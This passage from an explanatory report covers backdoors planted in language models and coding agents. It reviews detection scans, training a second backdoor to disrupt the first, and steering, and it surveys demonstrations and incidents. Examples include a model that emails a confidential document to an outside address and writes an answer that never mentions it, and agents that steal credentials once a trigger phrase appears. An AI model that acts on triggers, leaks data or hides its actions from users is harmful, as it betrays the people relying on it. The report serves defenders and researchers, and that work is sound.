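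A more serious problem is that 1,600 of the 2,000 examples used to plant the backdoors (80 per cent) were backdoor examples. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic attacks use 1 to 3 per cent, and that their method could do much worse at those rates.

The researchers' explanation of the method suggests that it would. The loop puts the model's reply where a user's message normally goes, so the model continues with the kind of message users wrote in its training data. Four fifths of those messages were triggers, so the model sometimes writes a trigger itself and reacts to it at the next step. In several chains, the researchers saw a request resembling a trigger one step before the planted output.

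If the chance of success is proportional to the share of backdoor examples, reducing that share from 80 to 2 per cent would cut the success rate to a fortieth, or roughly 0.5 per cent of chains. Twenty chains would then have about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a backdoored model. The clean models produced false alarms in 1.7 per cent of chains, so most alarms would be false even if half the models tested had backdoors. The relationship may not be proportional, since a model can memorise a rare example if training repeats it many times. Still, the five detections are not good evidence that the method would detect a model trained with a small share of backdoor examples.

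The defender must also know what to look for. In this study the backdoors produced labels that named a type of attack, which a keyword check can find. A slightly wrong answer or an unnecessary tool call would be harder to recognise. Other methods that rely on a model's answers also have restrictions. BAIT needs token probabilities as well as the text, and it failed to find the MetaBackdoor classification backdoors. ICLScan, another method that Hasan and Hossain review, had almost perfect scores with only 10 to 20 questions, but the defender must know the type of planted behaviour in advance.

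### Training over an unknown backdoor

A defender who cannot find the trigger may still be able to disrupt the planted behaviour. Ordinary training on clean data often fails to do this. In one of Khilar's tests, a full pass through clean data left attack success at 99 per cent, and the agent backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* also survived such training.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, from a team led by researchers at ServiceNow, tests a defence that uses a second backdoor. The defender first trains this backdoor into the suspect agent, with a known trigger and action, and then trains the agent to behave properly when that trigger appears. The aim is to disrupt the original backdoor too, although the defender never learns its trigger.

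The researchers tried this with Qwen3 8B agents that carried out simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. They ran 115 experiments with different pairs of backdoors. The two backdoors in a pair never shared a trigger or an action.

| State of the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Trigger still recognised, but original action gone ("rerouted") | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
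| Persisted | 15 |
| Not counted, because the second backdoor failed to take hold | 15 |

The paper's 56 per cent erasure rate excludes the 15 failures, which is reasonable because a defender who knows the second trigger can check whether it works and try again. In the 15 cases where the original backdoor persisted, its trigger still caused the harmful action at least half the time.

A rerouted backdoor could still do harm if the defender stopped after the first step. In 8 of the 19 cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time, and the researchers found the same effect in some of the cases counted as erased. They describe the second backdoor as harmless, but in the experiments its actions came from the same list as the attacker's, which included deleting files and transferring money.

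The second step, in which the agent unlearns the added backdoor, worked better. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger and complete the user's task reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action did the same in 14 of 18. The paper concludes that this step removes almost all the backdoors that survive the first step. But relatively few of the 40 runs involved backdoors that had fully persisted, so the 35 successes may overstate what a defender could expect in the hardest cases.

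The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. A defender would not know which type to choose, and the pattern may partly result from the experiment's design. The poisoned examples taught the agent to announce that it had recognised a trigger, using the same words for every trigger of one type, and real backdoors are unlikely to include such an announcement. Training on the second backdoor may have overwritten the link between the announcement and the original action.

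Agents with several backdoors were harder to clean. When the researchers planted two to four together, the first step removed only about 36 per cent of them. But when they assumed the defender knew one trigger and trained the agent to ignore it, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also fell below 5 per cent. Finding a single trigger, as Khilar's method tries to do, might therefore help remove more than one backdoor.

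After cleaning, the agents' overall performance stayed close to the unaltered model's range of 50 to 69 per cent of tasks completed, depending on the type of task. However, in a separate test of seven backdoors, two left the agent able to complete almost none of its tasks under the paper's usual training settings. A defender who plants a second backdoor would therefore have to test ordinary performance as well.

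An agent can behave normally after cleaning and still retain traces of the old trigger. In one cleaned agent that gave a harmless answer, the researchers examined which words the internal activations made more likely and found words related to the trigger in the intermediate layers. Similarly, Khilar's weight comparison still ranked a piece of the trigger first in a model whose backdoor had stopped working altogether. A scan after cleaning could therefore flag a backdoor that no longer works. It could also miss a working backdoor. Restoring all the weights that Khilar's method had examined to their original values left attack success at 97 per cent, so the changes that helped identify the trigger were not needed for the backdoor to work.

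All the decontamination experiments used one model and one set of simulated tasks. None included a comparison with the same agents given an equal amount of clean training instead, so it is unclear how much of the erasure in the first step came from the second backdoor rather than from further training of any kind.

### Filtering and steering

Once a defender knows part of the trigger, the simplest remedy may be to filter it out of every input. Khilar compared this with an edit that stops the model's early layers from responding to the recovered token. In six models where the backdoor had originally worked every time, average attack success fell to 10 per cent with the edit and 5 per cent with the filter. The filter had slightly less effect on clean accuracy. Unlike ONION, it removes a known token and does not need to identify suspicious words. It must be installed wherever the model runs,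 whereas the edit is part of the weights and is included in every copy.

Another approach, activation steering, adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations as it runs, without changing the weights. The list represents a direction that the defender hopes will push the model away from the planted behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used this method to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

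They were concerned about models whose publishers had removed the internal direction associated with refusals, much as Halloran's weight edit did. Such models are usually called "abliterated". More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have millions of downloads. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't indicate a backdoor.

The steering direction came from earlier work by Anthropic, which used a probe to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built it from the same six questions. This direction worked no better than random ones, and no single steering setting switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who had just downloaded the model would not know the trigger.

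The random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, and a backdoor may stop working only because the model no longer works properly. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so a good score would not show that the steered model was still usable. The result does not contradict Anthropic's work on detection, because a direction can indicate that a model is about to misbehave without causing the misbehaviour.

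### What a clean scan establishes

A scan that finds nothing makes a backdoor less likely only to the extent that the scan would have found one. Let p be the share of models with backdoors, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If the scanner does not flag a model, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

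In an invented example, a website hosts 10,000 fine-tuned models, 50 of which have backdoors. A scanner detects 90 per cent of the backdoors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean models.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |

The scan is useful because it reduces the share of models with a backdoor from one in 200 to about one in 1,950 among those that pass. But only 18 per cent of the flagged models have backdoors, so a company that discarded every flagged model would throw away more than four clean ones for each backdoored one. That may be acceptable if the company has plenty of alternatives. It would be unfair to accuse a publisher of an attack based on the scan alone.

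If half of the 50 backdoors use triggers that the scanner cannot recognise, such as the length of the input, it flags those models no more often than clean ones. About 27 backdoored models then pass, or one in 360 of all models that pass. If all 50 used such triggers, the rate among models that passed would be one in 200, the same as before the scan. The company would see the same clean result in each case, and it cannot know which kinds of backdoor are in circulation.

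Published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers chose to test, often in small models and without an attacker trying to evade the scanner. False-alarm rates are also uncertain. The highest rate compatible with Khilar's results on six clean models is 39 per cent. At that rate, the scanner in the example would wrongly flag about 3,900 clean models, and only about 1 per cent of all flagged models would have a backdoor.

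Khilar cites proofs, the first from 2022, that someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient examination of them. The proofs apply only to particular kinds of network, which don't include language models. Khilar also cites a 2026 paper arguing that backdoors planted by training on poisoned data can't be hidden this way, because an examiner with the weights could reconstruct anything a model can learn from such data. If that is right, most of the backdoors in these experiments are detectable in principle, but the argument doesn't provide a practical way to find them in a large model.

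## Demonstrations and incidents outside the laboratory

Security companies have planted similar behaviour in models that people use at work, most often in coding agents. A coding agent reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands, so a planted behaviour can do damage with permissions the developer has already granted.

On 12 November 2026, researchers from Microsoft's Defender group and its AI Red Team published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article about attacks on post-training, the stage at which developers fine-tune a raw model into a useful assistant or agent. They discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. A data supplier could poison a dataset, and someone who republishes a model could poison a checkpoint.

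Remote code execution is more serious than the leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, where agents sent out details of one customer or task. Someone who can run commands on a developer's computer can usually read whatever the developer can, including source code and passwords for other systems. Neither route changes the agent's own program, so a company could install a genuine, fully updated coding tool and still be exposed through the model it connects to.

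Two days earlier, Microsoft had described the method that directly edits fewer than ten neurons (see the discussion of scanners). A data supplier could not use this method, because it requires access to the weights.

### Demonstrations for under $100

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear described on X how she had made an open-weight model write insecure code. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works as an advocate for the software-security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026).

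Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even after being directly told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw kept appearing in answers to new requests, including those on subjects the examples had not covered.

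Antipov does not break down the cost. If the figure covers only rented computing, it leaves out Paxton-Fear's time, her expertise and any failed attempts. Antipov also does not mention a trigger. If the model wrote the flaw in reply to any suitable coding request, it did not have a backdoor, which by definition needs a trigger. In that case, anyone who ran an ordinary code scanner over a few dozen answers would have had a good chance of finding the flaw.

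Ten examples is far fewer than the 100 poisoned traces needed for one of the agent backdoors, but those traces were mixed with thousands of clean ones, and Antipov does not give the size of Paxton-Fear's training set. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter than small ones, though Antipov gives no figures for this. *Malice in Agentland* similarly found a jump in vulnerability between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

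The security company AISLE has published a better-measured demonstration, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, in which Mada used LoRA to plant the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. When asked to fix a security flaw in most software, the altered models did only that. In code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line that prints a message.

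Each model was given the same 941 tests. Every altered model added the line in all 613 tests that used kernel code and in none of the 328 that used other code. The unaltered models never added it, and the altered ones fixed the original flaw every time. Of the kernel tests, 463 used files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models had learned to recognise kernel code in general. However, those 463 tests came from only four files, and zero in 328 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1 per cent, so a busy team might occasionally see the line in other projects.

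Most of the academic experiments used much smaller models, and several older attacks barely worked when Li and colleagues repeated them on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Mada's results show that size and a newer design do not protect a model from someone who controls its whole fine-tuning set, but they don't show what someone who supplies only a small part of that set could do.

The planted line would also be conspicuous to anyone who read the whole change. Mada argues that a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was fixed would approve the change, but the test involved no reviewers. A real attacker would want the model to introduce a subtle vulnerability suited to code it had never seen. Mada says a model could learn to do this, but the experiment tested only the harmless line. The reported cost of about $30 covered only computing.

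*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) demonstrates data theft by a fine-tuned model. Kaplan, who works at the security company Origin, fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer and gave it the role of assistant to a researcher at a fictional drug company. When the researcher asked for help with a confidential document, the model called an email tool to send the data to an outside address, then wrote a helpful answer that did not mention the email. The tool was a dummy that sent nothing. Kaplan provides a worked example and a version for readers to try, but reports no success rate and warns that the model is weak.

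*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 putting a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model. When used in a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared, then stole credentials.

Companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to stress such dangers. The low costs are still believable, since Lermen and colleagues removed a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals for under $200 in 2023. But an attacker must also persuade someone to install the altered model, and neither Mada nor Kaplan tested that step. Mada writes that attacks of this kind have already happened "in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example. PoisonGPT was itself a demonstration. Its makers put a model that gave false answers on a public site, where it looked like the genuine one, but they did not show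 that it had harmed anyone.

### Models with their refusals openly removed

Many altered models are published online with labels describing the change. The clearest example is the 9,000 or more "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, whose publishers removed the refusals, often by editing the model directly instead of training it. Harabor and colleagues say that individuals upload most of these models, and that some users are safety researchers or red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses.

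The count equals about half a per cent of the 1.86 million models in the 2025 study of Hugging Face's family trees. It is a rough guide to how common such models are, because it leaves out models whose publishers removed refusals but used a different word, and it may include several quantized copies of the same altered model. Download counts do not show how many people use a model or what they use it for.

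None of this is evidence of a backdoor, though a backdoor would be harder to rule out in a model whose weights already differ from the official ones. A company that wants a customer-service model has no reason to accept that uncertainty.

### Malware in model files

Attackers have used model-sharing sites to spread malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from model poisoning. Malware is code hidden in a model file or its accompanying data, and it can run as soon as someone loads the file. In a poisoned model, the unwanted behaviour is in the weights, where a malware scanner will not find it.

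The security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) describes an upload from May 2026 whose file names suggested LoRA weights. Opening the files ran commands that examined the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The upload carried a warning that it was unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it.

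Other attackers have targeted the software around models. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* reports that a worm called Miasma spread through Microsoft's code repositories in June 2026 and targeted users of AI coding tools. Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected files. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building agents contained a program that stole credentials for cloud services.

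These incidents show that criminals are interested in people who build with AI, but the attackers used ordinary code rather than behaviour trained into a model. The incidents may also help explain why trained backdoors have not come to light, since a thief who can steal passwords through a poisoned software package has little need to train a model and wait for someone to deploy it.

### Reports of real harm

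In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. In August, the newsletter siliconsandstudio wrote in *Tech extra the model you downloaded* that no public evidence established a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Kaplan looked for signs that a state gives its laboratories backdoors to install and found none.

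These three statements leave out many possible cases. They could all be true even if there were a backdoor in a little-known model that one small firm had fine-tuned and another had downloaded. But they contain no example of a named deployer harmed by a fine-tuned backdoor or by a model trained to leak its system prompt.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A case becomes public only if someone notices the misbehaviour, traces it to the weights and reports it. A vulnerability in generated code looks like an ordinary mistake, and a leaked system prompt looks like the work of a clever user, since most of the applications that Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested leaked their prompts through the wording of the user's input alone.

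Suppose that N deployed models have backdoors and that each has a chance r of leading to a confirmed public report. If the cases are independent, the chance of no reports at all is

(1 − r)ᴺ

As an invented example, suppose victims notice one backdoor in ten, trace half of those to the weights and publish half of what they trace. Each backdoor then has a 2.5 per cent chance of being publicly reported (r = 0.025). With 20 backdoors in use, there would still be a 60 per cent chance of no public report. With 200, the chance would be below 1 per cent. On these figures, the absence of reports would be strong evidence against hundreds of backdoors but only weak evidence against 20. Someone who had thought zero and 20 equally likely would now put the chance of zero at about 62 per cent. The absence of reports is not a sign of hidden attacks either, since there would also be no reports if there were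 no attacks.

Kaplan describes a case from cryptography in which evidence of a backdoor took years to appear. In 2006, the US standards institute approved a random-number generator designed by the National Security Agency. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that it could contain a backdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it did, though Kaplan does not treat them as definitive confirmation.

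### Precautions for a deployer

Some companies run open-weight models on their own machines so that no outside provider sees their data. ekr (2026), in *AI security policy*, considers this somewhat safer than using a hosted model, but warns that a local model may still act maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. Kaplan cites a study in which DeepSeek R1 still censored its answers when run offline. This censorship is well known and not a hidden backdoor, but it shows that running a model locally does not remove behaviour its developer trained into it.

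A deployer can at least check a file's hash to confirm that it is the file it meant to download. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes it. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a malicious fine-tuned copy is a new file with a new hash, so it does not affect anyone who accepts only the official release. This check would have exposed a republished SOS model. Vaughan (2026) recommends recording the hash before using a fine-tuned model and checking it at the start of a session, which would also reveal a file replaced after installation.

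Adapters need to be checked as well as base models. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) describes how an adapter of only 35 megabytes can make a trusted model steal data. In that scenario, a company has evaluated the base model and found it clean, but the evaluation does not cover what the adapter adds.

A matching hash does not show that a model is safe, because the official file will contain the behaviour if the original developer or one of its data suppliers planted it. Semgrep compares this problem to one that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984, in which a compiler, the program that turns source code into working software, secretly adds a backdoor to everything it builds, so reading the source code would not reveal it. flyingpenguin replies that the solution is to rebuild the model independently from documented data. This requires the data to be public, which is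 not the case for most downloaded models, and few deployers could afford to retrain a large model.

Limiting a model's permissions helps even when the deployer cannot establish where the model came from. Vaughan advises running open-weight models in a sandbox (a closed environment) with no network access. The email in Kaplan's demonstration could not have left such an environment. If an agent needs network access, Kaplan recommends comparing its actions with the user's request. The drug researcher would have seen nothing wrong in the chat, but a log of tool calls would have shown an email that nobody had asked for. Origin sells software for this monitoring, but a company can also keep its own log and require a person to approve messages to new addresses.

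A sandbox does not protect against insecure code from a model, because developers will copy the code out and use it elsewhere. They can run the same security checks on it as on human-written code. They can also ask why each changed line is there, which would have exposed the line Mada planted. Mada advises deployers to test a downloaded model on their own kind of work, especially in areas an attacker would most want to target, because a model that performs well in a general demonstration may behave differently on that work.

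Secrets do not belong in a system prompt, whether or not anyone has altered the model. The travel company in the earlier example could keep the key to its mapping service in its own software. When the model requests a map, the software adds the key and contacts the service, so the key never enters the model's input. The booking software can also enforce the refund limit, so a customer who obtains the prompt learns the limit but cannot exceed it. Similarly, a coding agent's operator can keep passwords out of any files and settings the agent can read, and give it only short-lived credentials for the current task.
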